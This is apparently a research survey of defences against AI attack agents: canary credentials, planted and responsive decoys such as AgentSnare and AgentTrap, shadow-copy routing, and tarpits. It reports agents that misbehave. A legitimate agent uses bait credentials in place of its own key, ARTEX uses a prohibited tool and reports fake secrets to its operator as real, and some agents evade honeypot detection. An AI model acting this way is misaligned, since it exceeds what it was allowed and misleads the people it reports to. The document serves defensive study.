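Legitimate AI agents can also touch decoys, which weakens the assumption that only attackers do. In one of the team tests, Ghifiardi gave the legitimate agent the correct key in its prompt. The agent still opened the debugging page, used the canary key it found there instead of its own, and lost its access. In a later test with the larger model, the legitimate agent saw the bait but did not use it. These were single runs with small models, so they show that the mistake can happen but cannot show how common it is.

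Tracebit describes a similar problem among its customers, whose engineers run coding agents on laptops that hold real cloud credentials. The agents read whatever they can reach, including canaries. Tracebit's canaries raise an alert as soon as someone reads them, whereas Ghifiardi's canary key did so only when someone used it. Alerting on reads gives the defender more time, but it also flags harmless agents that are only looking around. In the team test, the defender lost between 39 and 59 seconds by waiting for the attackers to use the key.

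Even a low rate of false alarms matters if legitimate agents are much more common than attackers. Suppose an organisation sees 1,000 legitimate agent sessions for every attack, and 1% of those legitimate sessions set off a canary. The organisation would get ten false alarms for every real alarm, even if the canary caught every attacker. If each alarm permanently cancelled the agent's credentials, staff might soon switch that response off.

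Tracebit lets customers list the coding agents they have approved, starting with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Alerts show whether an approved agent was involved, and the software teaches approved agents to avoid canaries. This should reduce false alarms, but it may also make canaries less likely to catch an approved agent that starts to misbehave.

To limit the harm from mistakes, Ghifiardi instead recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a limited measure that the defender can undo. In the experiments, a client that used the canary key lost access to one service for 15 minutes, while other clients could carry on working. This would delay a legitimate agent by 15 minutes and give the security team time to find out who had used the key.

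The suspension also gives defenders more time to respond. If a program had suspended Tracebit's attackers for 15 minutes when they first touched a canary, the defenders' median lead would have grown from 8 minutes to about 23, assuming that each agent had no other way in and resumed where it had left off. Defenders would still have to close the weakness or cancel the stolen credentials before the suspension ended. Ghifiardi later changed the gateway so that a new alert renews the suspension if the agent comes back and touches the bait again.

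## Can decoys draw an agent away from the real target?

Unlike a tripwire, which protects a system only if a person or program responds to the alert, a decoy can protect it without any response, as long as the agent stays busy with the decoy and never attacks the real target. In published experiments, clues that defenders planted in advance stopped an agent running on an older model but had no effect on newer ones. Decoys that respond to the agent's actions have done better. One of them, AgentSnare, kept agents running on four models from exploiting any of 15 vulnerable web applications. The agents could reach those applications throughout, so only their own choices and a limited budget kept them away.

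### Decoys planted in advance

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025), Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky describe 15 techniques for planting misleading material where an attack agent will read it. Some hide valuable information from the agent, some lure it towards fake assets, and others trap it in pointless work. Most use plausible false information rather than prompt injection. The researchers also released CHeaT, a tool that plants the material automatically.

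Several of the techniques exploit the tendency of agents at the time to follow one lead to its end before trying another. The researchers gave one agent, PentestGPT, a file server on which a folder with an enticing name held 250 more folders, one inside another. In 20 trials, the agent consistently reached the deepest folder.

In the full test, PentestGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacked 11 capture-the-flag machines. It attacked each machine three times without a defence and three times with ten pieces of planted material. With the defence in place, the agent never got past the first stage, finding a way in. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues therefore reported a 100% success rate for the defence, but that figure includes four machines that the agent never broke into even without it.

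Individual pieces of planted material were less reliable, and worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers counted false information as having worked as soon as the agent added it to its notes, even if the attack later succeeded.

The researchers also tried making the agent suspicious. When they gave it excerpts from their own description of the defence, the planted material's success rate fell only from 84% to 78%. Telling the agent to avoid such material cut the rate to about 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of the harmless material, which would leave it little to work with.

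*Perry* (2025) reported a similar result in a small experiment on a network of several machines. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in two of ten attacks without decoys and in none of ten with fixed decoys, which drew about 90% of its commands. Two thefts are too few to show that the decoys prevented theft. Even if the decoys had no effect, both thefts would have fallen among the attacks without decoys about 24% of the time.

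Newer models were much harder to distract. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys, adapted from CHeaT and similar work, on 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, the benchmark of real web application flaws. The attackers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, giving 60 attacker-task pairs. Each agent had three attempts per task, with up to 200 tool calls in each.

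Without a defence, the agents exploited the real application in 29 of the 60 pairs. With all 13 decoys in place, they again exploited it in 29, and the count for each model was unchanged. Eight of the decoys prompted no action that the researchers could attribute to them. The other five each diverted the agent for one or two actions.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues looked through the records of the attacks and found three reasons:

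- Six decoys had nothing to do with what the agent was trying at the time, so it ignored them.
- Five were easy to disprove, and the agent dropped them after one or two checks.
- Two could not compete with the real target, where the agent had already confirmed a way in.

The two studies differ in more than the models they tested, so their different results may not mean that models have outgrown fixed decoys. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues spread their material through machines that the agent had to explore, and chose it from the combinations that had worked best in earlier tests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues put theirs mainly into the text of web pages, and compared it with a system of their own. Repeating CHeaT's original test with a current model would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

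### Fixed decoys that are costly to disprove

Fixed decoys can still distract recent models if checking them takes enough work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied agents that search a program's source code for vulnerabilities. In 300 recorded searches, checking a suspected flaw took about 11 times as long as coming up with it, and the agents ran out of budget before they could check everything. The effort that a decoy absorbs, on average, is therefore

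expected effort = (chance that the agent checks the decoy) × (average effort once it starts checking)

A decoy has to score well on both factors. The most common failures in the AgentSnare study fit this formula, since the agents never checked the irrelevant decoys and disproved the flimsy ones almost at once.

The RedHerring system adds code that looks vulnerable but is safe, because the dangerous part runs only under a condition that no input can meet. The defender can easily prove this with a secret, but an agent without the secret would have to solve a hard mathematical problem to be sure.

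Five models searched 70 versions of open-source programs, with and without five such decoys in each, for up to three hours at a time. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities the models found by 38.7% to 60.4%. The reduction was larger for models that spent more of their effort on decoys. The effect weakened when Zhang and colleagues replaced the hard condition with one that was easy to rule out.

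The researchers also warned one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that the code might contain decoys. Given this warning for both versions, it still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities in the code with decoys than in the original code. Without the warning, it found 60.4% fewer.

These agents were reading code rather than attacking a live system, and they still found roughly 40% to 60% as many vulnerabilities as before. One vulnerability may be enough for an attacker. But the decoys reduced the number found even though they never changed during the search, which shows that being fixed is not the whole problem with fixed decoys.

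### Decoys that respond to the agent

A language model can also write the decoy's responses during the attack. *Honeyval* (2026) tested web honeypots and found that attack agents sent about 2.6 times as many requests to those run by language models as to those that followed fixed rules. The tests measured how long the honeypots kept an agent engaged, which is useful for studying attackers but doesn't show that a real target nearby would be safer.

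AgentTrap, built by Wang, Yu and Sun, was tested beside a real target. It gives a web application fake addresses that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Once an agent requests one, a language model writes each reply, using the agent's earlier requests and the real application's current state to keep the replies believable. If the agent keeps probing, the decoy gradually shows stronger signs of a weakness.

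Eight publicly available attack agents, each run on two models, attacked an application with one real vulnerability and one decoy. Each of the 16 agent-model pairings ran three times under each of four conditions.

| Defence | Runs that compromised the real target | Runs that gave up the attacker's key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) | – |
| Fixed decoy | 44 of 48 (91.7%) | 0 of 48 |
| Responsive decoy on a fixed schedule | 43 of 48 (89.6%) | 5 of 48 (10.4%) |
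| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) | 9 of 48 (18.8%) |

AgentTrap did best, but the agents still succeeded against it in almost four out of five runs. If the runs are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ .03 for AgentTrap against no defence, but p ≈ .15 against the fixed decoy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that responding to the agent helped.

The benefit was also uneven. Five of the eight successes that AgentTrap prevented were in two pairings, both using the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In ten of the 16 pairings, the agent compromised the real target in every run.

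AgentTrap also tries to make the agent hand over its own API key, the secret code that gives its operator access to a paid model. A defender could in principle report a captured key to the model's provider, which could cancel it and leave the agent without a model. The experiment ended once the decoy had the key, so it doesn't show whether reporting the key would stop the agent in time.

All nine captured keys came from two of the eight agents, CAI and PentestAgent. CAI gave up its key even though its instructions told the model to check responses for malicious content. Wang, Yu and Sun found that three agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its attack tools in an isolated environment without access to the key, so it could not have handed the key over even if the model had been fooled.

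Other researchers have used honeypots to run code on the attacker's machine. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, consider such methods unsuitable for general use because they can count as "hack-back", or attacking the attacker.

### How AgentSnare works

AgentSnare gives the agent a whole fake computer to explore, and builds it as the agent goes along. A small program in front of the real application adds hints of a maintenance login to the application's responses. An agent that follows the hints arrives at what looks like the command line of a server. From then on, AgentSnare handles each command in four steps:

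1. Ordinary software checks whether the command concerns something that already exists in the fake computer, such as a file the agent has opened before. If so, it answers directly, without a language model.
2. If the agent asks for something new, a small language model proposes a response. It bases the proposal on the agent's earlier commands, a profile of the real server and a map of the leads that the agent could plausibly find next. A configuration file, for instance, might contain a password for a fake database.
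3. The software checks the proposal. The response has to fit the command, agree with everything the agent has already seen and reveal nothing secret about the real system. If the proposal fails, the agent gets an ordinary error message.
4. If it passes, the software adds the new facts to a permanent record, which the researchers call a ledger, and shows the agent the result.

The ledger keeps the fake computer consistent, so if the agent changes a file and comes back to it 50 commands later, the change is still there. Together, the steps address the weaknesses of the fixed decoys by producing responses that relate to what the agent is currently trying, remain believable when the agent checks them, and lead to something else worth investigating.

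Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model, a version of Qwen3-4B with 4 billion parameters, on simulated attacks. One copy of a larger model played the attacker, and another wrote three candidate responses to each command. For each candidate, the simulation sampled four possible next moves by the attacker. It selected the candidate with the highest retention, the share of next moves in which the attacker kept exploring the decoy. This produced 24,807 training examples, none of which used CVE-Bench data.

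Using a small model keeps the defence cheap. On a single graphics processor, the median response took about 0.16 seconds, even with 32 attacks at once. The researchers estimate that leading commercial models would cost between $81 and $485 an hour under the same load, so an attacker could run up the defender's bill.

### Delay, Divert and Defuse

Wang, Zhao and colleagues introduced three further measures because a count of successful exploits does not show what an agent did during the attack. Suppose an agent makes T tool calls in total and first enters the decoy at call τ.

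Delay = (calls to the decoy) / T

Divert = (calls to the decoy after call τ) / (T − τ)

Defuse = (completion reports based on evidence from the decoy) / (all valid completion reports)

Delay is the share of the whole attack that takes place in the decoy. Divert is the same share counted only from when the agent entered the decoy, so it shows how well the decoy keeps an agent it has already attracted. Defuse is the share of completion reports (the agent's claims that it has achieved its goal) that are based on fake evidence.

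For example, suppose an agent enters the decoy at call 100 of 200 and then sends 60 of its remaining 100 calls there. Its Divert is 60%. Its Delay is 30.5%, because the decoy received 61 of the 200 calls, counting call 100.

The researchers compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots that imitate a command line. Cowrie is a well-known open-source honeypot with a fixed set of files and scripted replies. HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies. The same hints pointed to all three, so the comparison mostly measures what happened after an agent arrived.

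| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Real targets exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

AgentSnare performed best on every measure. Its strongest result was against Claude Opus 4.6, which exploited 13 of the 15 applications when they had no defence, nine with Cowrie, seven with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare.

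Cowrie's contents are fixed, like the 13 planted clues, but agents exploited ten fewer targets with Cowrie than with the clues. Cowrie gives an agent a place to explore, whereas most of the clues led nowhere. Part of the benefit of responsive decoys may therefore come from giving the agent somewhere to go, and the rest from adapting to what it does.

The agents had failed on 31 of the 60 pairs without any defence, so only the other 29 could show whether the defence helped. With no successes in those 29, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12%. Chance also visibly affected these results, since MiniMax M3 exploited two applications without a defence and three with HoneyLLMd.

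### Which parts of AgentSnare mattered

To see what each part of the system contributed, the researchers removed or replaced parts and tested the results against a different attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. It exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they had the full system. It exploited three when the trained model was replaced with the same model before training, and one when GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, wrote the responses. When GPT-6 Luna improvised each reply without the fake operating system and its ledger, the attacker exploited four.

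The pattern suggests that keeping the decoy consistent matters at least as much as using a stronger model, but with 15 applications, a difference between zero and three or four could easily be chance. The other measures also changed only slightly. For example, without training, Delay fell by 4.0 percentage points and Defuse by 5.9.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran a harder test with Rouxii, an attack agent that looks for signs of honeypots and changes course when it suspects one. Running on GPT-5.4, Rouxii exploited three applications when no defence was in place, one with HoneyLLMd and none with AgentSnare.

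Rouxii still sent 39.6% of its calls to AgentSnare's decoy, slightly more than the 37.7% that GPT-5.4 sent in the main test. But the share of completion reports based on fake evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. Suspicion therefore seems to have affected how much the agent trusted its findings more than where it spent its time. Going from three exploited applications to none is only a small improvement, so the test provides little evidence of how AgentSnare would perform against a stronger model that expects deception.

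### Does protection last if the real target stays open?

AgentSnare does not block anything. The real application still works, including its vulnerability, and the agents kept sending it some of their calls. Roh and colleagues point out that AgentTrap does not block anything either, and that both protect the asset only "while the agent prefers the bait".

An agent that already has a working route may not prefer it, as Ghifiardi's test with the leaked key showed.

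This suggests that decoys work best when the real weakness is hard to find, and the results partly fit that idea. AgentTrap's real target was easy, since agents compromised it in 95.8% of undefended runs, and the decoy made only a modest difference. AgentSnare's targets were harder, and AgentSnare prevented every exploit. Claude Opus 4.6 fits the idea less well, because it exploited most of those targets when they were undefended but none when AgentSnare was used. However, it had three attempts at each target, so even the ones it exploited may have been difficult for it.

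AgentSnare limited agents to 200 calls, but a real attacker could pay for more. If an agent uses all 200, a Delay of 49.9% leaves it about 100 for everything outside the decoy. With about 400 calls, it would have 200 for everything else if it kept dividing them in the same way. AISI's agents kept improving on its cyber ranges as their budgets rose tenfold, so AgentSnare's result may not hold for longer attacks.

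Lost calls probably do not explain the whole effect. For Claude Opus 4.6, Delay was 34.1% with HoneyLLMd and 47.0% with AgentSnare, which leaves at most 132 and 106 calls outside the decoy. It seems unlikely that 26 fewer calls alone would reduce the number of exploited applications from seven to none. The agent may also have believed that it had succeeded, since 92% of its completion reports with AgentSnare relied on fake evidence. An agent that thinks it has reached its goal has less reason to keep looking for the real target. But agents facing AgentSnare made an average of about four completion reports per run, so a false success did not always end the attack.

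Researchers could separate these explanations by giving undefended agents only 100 calls. If the agents still exploited most of the 29 targets, the lost calls could not explain AgentSnare's success. Giving agents 400 or 1,000 calls with AgentSnare in place would show whether the protection lasts or only delays the exploit.

Repeated attacks are a further risk. If the true success rate were at the upper limit of 12% for each set of three attempts, and the sets were independent, an attacker who ran ten sets would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. The real rate may be far lower, but 29 pairs are too few to show that.

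An agent reveals itself when it enters a decoy, which gives the defender a chance to cut it off. AgentSnare's hints lead to a login that ordinary users have no reason to try, so using it could trigger the kind of automatic revocation that Ghifiardi tested. The decoy would then only need to attract the agent once, before it exploited the real application, rather than hold its attention for the rest of the attack.

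## Can a detected agent be moved to a copy of the system?

A defender who has detected an attack agent can, instead of refusing its requests, answer them from a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the real service, and let the agent attack that. Roh and colleagues tested this on two attackers. One of them, ARTEX, broke into at least half of its targets when they were undefended. With the shadow copy in place, it compromised none of the real applications, though its exploits often worked on the clone. The test set-up identified exactly which requests came from the attacker, information that a defender on the open internet would not have.

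### Older systems that serve attackers from a copy

The idea is about twenty years old. *Detecting Targeted Attacks Using Shadow Honeypots* (Anagnostakis, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2005) addressed a problem with anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual traffic. If they are sensitive enough to avoid missing attacks, they also flag many legitimate requests. The paper proposed using a sensitive detector and sending everything it flagged to a second instance of the application, the shadow honeypot. This instance ran the same code with extra checks that caught attacks as they happened. The prototype checked only for attempts to write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data.

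When the checks detected an attack, the system undid whatever the request had changed and set a filter to block further attacks of that kind. When they found nothing, the user still got the normal answer, a little late, because the shadow and the ordinary instance shared all their data. The checks slowed the Apache web server by about 20%, but only for flagged requests. The prototype could not undo a change that the application had already sent to a program on another machine.

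Honey-patches, which Araujo, Hamlen and colleagues introduced in 2014, work only on flaws that the defender already knows about. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* illustrates them with a program that reads an item from a list without checking that the item exists. An ordinary patch adds the check and aborts if the item is missing. A honey-patch adds the same check but moves the attacker's connection to an isolated decoy if the item is missing, so the attacker doesn't find out that the defender has fixed the flaw.

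*Lessons Learned from SunDEW* (2020) describes another system that redirects malicious requests to a clone. According to the paper, one reason to prefer redirection is that more obvious responses, such as ending the session, adding delays or temporarily blocking the application, might tip off the attacker. This argument seems at least as strong for attack agents, since they can replan.

### How the gingerbread house works

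Roh and colleagues combine a shadow copy with decoys that a language model plans in advance. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an analyst and a designer, prepare the defence for each application. The analyst is not told which flaw the application contains. It reads the application's code and configuration, probes a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. The designer then plans fake pages, fake endpoints (addresses that accept requests from programs), hints that lead to them, honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks reject a plan if a decoy's address already exists on the real application or if the decoys would change how the application behaves. Planning typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

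During an attack, a router sits in front of the application. It is an ordinary program that follows the plan without consulting a language model, and it keeps each client in one of three states:

1. **Normal.** The client's requests go to the real application.
2. **Suspect.** The client has sent something that resembles an attack, or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist. Its requests still go to the real application.
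3. **Confirmed.** The client has opened a decoy, used a honeytoken, or sent an apparent attack to one of the places on the analyst's list. Every new request goes to the shadow copy.

A client can move forward through these states but never back. The shadow copy has its own network and storage and holds a fake secret, so an exploit that works there gives the attacker nothing of value from the real system. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds.

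AgentSnare's decoys had to stay more attractive than the real application for the whole attack. Here, the agent can no longer choose between the real application and a decoy once the router confirms the detection. The move to the copy takes effect with the agent's next request, so the defence works if confirmation comes before an exploit succeeds.

The researchers also tested an augmented version that used stricter rules to confirm clients and had a language model add new decoys to the shadow copy once the attacker was there.

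### The three experiments

The first experiment used the 40 tasks of CVE-Bench, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker. Roh and colleagues had developed the defence using the same tasks and attacker, and the designer's instructions included observations of this attacker on these tasks. The second experiment kept the tasks but used ARTEX, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the attacker. For the third, the researchers built 20 new tasks that shared no flaw or application with CVE-Bench and had played no part in the design.

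All the agents worked in the zero-day setting, meaning they had no description of the flaw. They had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts, whether or not a defence was in place.

| Attacker and tasks | Real compromise, no defence | Real compromise, planned decoys and router | Real compromise, augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
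| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only 31 of ARTEX's 40 CVE-Bench runs against the basic version were valid. Two applications failed to start properly, and in seven runs ARTEX used a web tool that the rules prohibited. None of those seven runs compromised the real application either.

Zero successes in 31 valid runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.2%, and zero in 20 with up to 16.8%. A stricter calculation counts only the tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defence, because only those could show a benefit. There were 30 such validly tested tasks, 15 in each experiment, which gives an upper limit of 11.6%.

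The reduction itself is very unlikely to be due to chance. In each ARTEX experiment, 15 tasks had different outcomes with and without the basic defence, and in all 15, ARTEX succeeded only without it. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 16,000 times.

Opus did better against the defence than ARTEX, even though Roh and colleagues had developed the defence against Opus. One of Opus's five successes was a leak of the real secret before the router confirmed the agent, and the other four were exploits. Since a confirmed client's new requests can't reach the real application, Opus presumably sent those exploits before it was confirmed. Roh and colleagues kept only totals for this experiment, so they can't check how the exploits happened. A stronger agent may need fewer stray requests to find a flaw, which would give the router fewer chances to notice the agent.

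### How quickly the router confirmed ARTEX

The router confirmed ARTEX after a median of 26.9 seconds and six requests on CVE-Bench, and 20.2 seconds and five requests on the new tasks. The shadow copy then answered nearly all later requests, which was a median of 95.2% of all requests in a run on CVE-Bench and 93.2% on the new tasks.

Fake endpoints and other decoys confirmed ARTEX in 23 of the 51 valid runs, a smaller share than the name "gingerbread house" suggests. Honeytokens confirmed it in none. In the other 28 runs, the confirming signal was an apparent attack on a place that the analyst had listed, which a well-configured detector could have caught without any bait.

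The bait mattered more when the analyst missed the flaw. The analyst's list included the flawed code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. Among the 15 tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defence and that had a valid defended run, the analyst missed the flaw in six. The router still confirmed ARTEX in time in all six, because the agent first touched a decoy or attacked another place on the list.

One of the six, ARTEX, sent 31,409 requests to an upload address that did not exist, and the router confirmed it as an attacker only when it opened a decoy 133 seconds into the attack. If that address had been the vulnerable one, the requests would have reached it. The defence therefore works better against attackers that explore before they find the flaw. An agent that went straight to a flaw missing from the analyst's list, as Ghifiardi's small model went straight to the leaked key, could succeed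 here too.

The analyst, Claude Opus 4.8, may also have read about some of the flaws in these tasks during training, since they became public between 2017 and 2024. It would not have that advantage against a new flaw.

### Where the exploits went

Roh and colleagues ran the benchmark's grader on both the real application and the shadow copy, which let them distinguish between two explanations for the zeros. ARTEX would have succeeded less often on both if the defence had made the flaws harder to exploit, whereas its successes would have appeared on the shadow copy if the defence had only moved the attacker.

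Without a defence, ARTEX exploited the real application on 20 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 15 of the 20 new ones. With the basic defence, it exploited the shadow copy on 14 of the CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the new ones. With the augmented version, those numbers rose to 21 and 14.

The basic defence may still have prevented some exploits. Of the 30 tasks that ARTEX had solved without a defence and that also had a valid defended run, it exploited the shadow copy on 22 and failed on eight. It also succeeded on three tasks that it had failed without a defence. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 23% of the time, so the experiments can't show whether the decoys and delays stopped a few exploits or ARTEX's results just varied from run to run.

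Since most of the exploits work on the shadow copy, the defender depends on the copy being isolated from the real network. Many of the tasks involve flaws that let an attacker run its own code on the server, and an attacker that could reach the real network from there would defeat the defence. But the defender does get a recording of an exploit against the same code the real application runs, and could use it to find and patch the flaw.

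The augmented version's language model cost about $1.80 to $1.90 per attack and did not significantly improve the results. Opus's successes fell from five to one, but that difference could easily be chance (p = .22). With ARTEX, the basic version had left no room for improvement. Responsive decoys could help more in AgentSnare, because the augmented version added its extra decoys only after the agent had lost access to the real application.

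### What ARTEX told its operator

ARTEX writes up its findings, so Roh and colleagues could also check whether it treated the fake secrets it found as real. For each of the 110 valid runs across both versions of the defence, their software picked out the first value in ARTEX's output that was formatted like a secret.

In 55 runs, that value was a planted fake. ARTEX did not record the fake as a finding in 18 of these runs, recorded it but questioned it in seven, and reported it as genuine in the other 30. In 20 of those 30, ARTEX had no working exploit on either copy, so the operator would have received a false report of success based entirely on a decoy.

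ARTEX sometimes recognised one decoy but still trusted another. In ten reports it called some item a decoy or trap, and in five of those it still presented a planted secret as genuine. In one, it worked out that a leaked administrator password was fake but reported a fake key from the same file as real. The reports don't give the order in which ARTEX found the items, so it is unclear whether spotting a decoy made it more careful afterwards.

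Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs. Its results are hard to compare with ARTEX's because Opus had to choose one answer and write it to a file, while the researchers extracted ARTEX's answers from its reports and command output. Opus was also told to note any decoys it saw. A language model helped to classify ARTEX's reports, and no second coder checked the classifications.

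False reports could help a defender even though they don't protect the application. An operator who receives a fake key may stop the attack or waste time trying to use the key. These experiments had no operator, so they can't show which is more likely.

### Can the router keep track of the attacker?

In the experiments, the attacker's traffic and the harmless test traffic reached the router through separate channels, so the router never had to work out which client had sent a request. Roh and colleagues call this the most exposed assumption in their design. A deployed router would have to identify clients by something like a session or network address, and a confirmed attacker that came back with a different one would be treated as a normal client again.

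Real attackers already change network addresses automatically. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a framework of AI agents that compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and rotated its addresses without an operator. A router that identified visitors by address alone might have treated that one attacker as many new visitors.

Recognising the agent by its behaviour might help. Pasquini and colleagues built honeypot services that draw out differences between agents, and used the records to infer which model and harness an attacker was using. They identified the model correctly about 90% of the time from 15 candidates, and the harness 92% of the time from four. Agents told to hide their identity still left useful evidence in their behaviour.

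But identifying the model and harness doesn't identify who is running them. Two criminals running ARTEX on the same model could look the same, and so could an attacker and a legitimate developer who both used a popular coding agent. The method also analyses the records afterwards, whereas a router has to decide within a few requests. It might support a suspicion that a confirmed attacker has returned, but it would be weak grounds for moving a client to the shadow copy.

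### Would blocking the client have worked as well?

Roh and colleagues compared their defence with no defence, but did not test a router that confirmed clients in the same way and then returned errors instead of moving them to a copy. Such a router would presumably have kept ARTEX away from the real application just as well within a single run, since either response takes effect at the same moment. They also can't say how much their system adds to a conventional web application firewall.

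Any advantage of the shadow copy over blocking must come from what the agent does next. A blocked agent can detect that something has changed and look for another way in, while an agent on the shadow copy may carry on as before. In the third experiment, ARTEX kept sending requests for a median of almost 25 minutes after confirmation, roughly its whole time limit. But it had only one target and one identity, so it might have achieved just as little in that time if it had been blocked.

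A fairer test would give agents several targets, or let them return as new clients, and compare blocking them with an error against redirecting them after the same detections. If blocked agents came back sooner or did more damage elsewhere than redirected ones, it would be worth running a shadow copy, a second, isolated instance of every protected application. Otherwise, blocking would be simpler and safer.

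Repeated runs would also help, because agents vary a great deal between runs and the analysis uses only one run per task under each condition. On one task, Opus compromised the application with the basic defence in place but failed without it. All of ARTEX's runs also shared a memory that sometimes contained records of earlier attacks on the same flaw. When the researchers excluded the tasks where they had found such records, the remaining differences still all favoured the basic defence, by 13 tasks to none and 11 to none.

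### What happens to a legitimate user

To check for false alarms, Roh and colleagues ran a harmless program that followed links on each application. In 117 runs, the router never confirmed the program as an attacker. It marked the program as a suspect twice, both times on the same application, where broken links produced a burst of errors.

This is a mild test because the program did not log in, search, upload files or use the application the way other software does, and those activities are the most likely to resemble an attack. Legitimate AI agents may be even harder for the router to classify correctly, because they sometimes explore and use bait, as one did in the test by Ghifiardi's team.

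A mistake would also do more harm here than in the older system. Anagnostakis and colleagues could tolerate a detector that flagged too much, because their shadow shared its data with the real application and served legitimate users correctly. Roh and colleagues have to keep the data separate because they let the attacker's exploit run. If the router wrongly confirmed a customer as an attacker, the customer would see a site that appeared to work and might place an order that never reached the company. The router would keep sending that customer to the copy until an operator noticed, so Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release a client.

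## Can tarpits, rate limits and wasted work exhaust an agent?

A defender can also leave an agent on the real system and make its progress slow and expensive. If the defender mistakes a customer for an attacker, this usually delays the customer's order rather than blocking it. In October 2026, Tracebit reported that a set of nine traps cut the share of attack runs reaching any objective from 99% to 19%. But much of that fall could be due to one trap, which steered agents away from real targets without exhausting them. The strongest model still succeeded in eight runs out of ten.

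### What an agent can run out of

An attack agent has limited time, tokens and space in its context window, and its operator has limited money. Slow answers mostly use up time. If a server adds s seconds to each of n answers, and the agent waits for each answer before sending its next request, the agent loses n × s seconds. Roh and colleagues added delays of two to four seconds to deceptive answers. Over 200 requests, this would slow an agent by about 7 to 13 minutes, though the researchers did not test the delays separately.

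A cap on requests mainly slows agents that guess a lot, because an attack that needs N requests under a cap of R requests per minute takes at least about N/R minutes. With a cap of 60 per minute, the 31,409 requests that ARTEX sent to a non-existent upload address would have taken almost nine hours. The same cap would not have slowed the small model that stole Ghifiardi's records with six requests in about a minute.

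Account lockout, which suspends an account after several wrong passwords, limits the number of guesses however slowly they arrive. It also lets an attacker lock out the account's real owner.

False leads use up tokens, and the cost compounds, because a simple harness sends the model the whole record of the attack again on every turn. If each turn adds a tokens to the record, the total that the model has processed after n turns is

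a + 2a + … + na = a × n(n + 1)/2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads the full history every turn, it reads about 5 million tokens over 100 turns and about 20 million over 200, so doubling the length of the attack roughly quadruples how much it reads. Real bills grow more slowly because many providers charge less for repeated text and many harnesses summarise old turns. Summaries can also lose details the agent needs later.

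Attackers can exhaust legitimate agents too. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence for these agents and tests three kinds of attack: making the context grow on every turn, padding the results of tool calls, and causing errors that send the agent into a loop. An attacker's harness could use similar protections, such as a spending limit for each run. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes using wasted work against AI-run scams by keeping them busy with harmless, low-value tasks.

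Older agents wasted a lot of effort even when nobody was trying to distract them. *AIRTBench* (2025) gave 12 models 70 challenges in attacking AI systems. Successful runs used an average of 8,600 tokens over 19 turns, and failed runs used 49,200 over 186. The most expensive failure cost $133.35, compared with $6.06 for the most expensive success. Failed runs would cost more anyway, because they include the hardest challenges and don't end early with a success. Still, the gap suggests that these agents were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working.

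Wasting an agent's tokens can cost the defender money too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that keeping one agent in AgentSnare's decoy took about 134,000 tokens per task. Those tokens would cost the defender between $0.72 and $3.61 if a leading commercial model replaced the small one. Tracebit's traps are fixed, so they use no tokens.

### Many copies and many addresses

Delays matter less to an attacker who runs many copies of an agent at once. Each copy waits as long as a single agent would, but the waits overlap, and only one copy has to succeed. Running k copies costs about k times as much, so the attacker saves time but not money. The extra copies also create more chances to set off a canary. Tracebit quotes a warning from an OpenAI talk that attackers "will soon intentionally optimize and deploy agent collectives".

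How well a rate limit works also depends on how the service tells clients apart. If it caps each network address separately, an attacker with k addresses has k times the allowance, and the minimum duration falls from N/R to N/(kR). A cap on each account has the same weakness if accounts are easy to create. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, note that fake accounts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) can overwhelm a service even when every account is validly registered.

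One proposed defense makes each visitor solve text puzzles before getting access. The puzzles take a language model up to 9.2 times as much work to solve as to generate. On a test website, an agent solved all of them in two to five minutes. People took 11 minutes and solved only some, which is a serious drawback for any site with human visitors.

Kumar and colleagues designed the puzzles to deter bulk copying of websites and floods of requests, where the work adds up with every visit. An intruder may need to get in only once, in which case the puzzles would add a few minutes to the attack. That delay helps only if the defender is already responding.

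### Tracebit's test of nine traps

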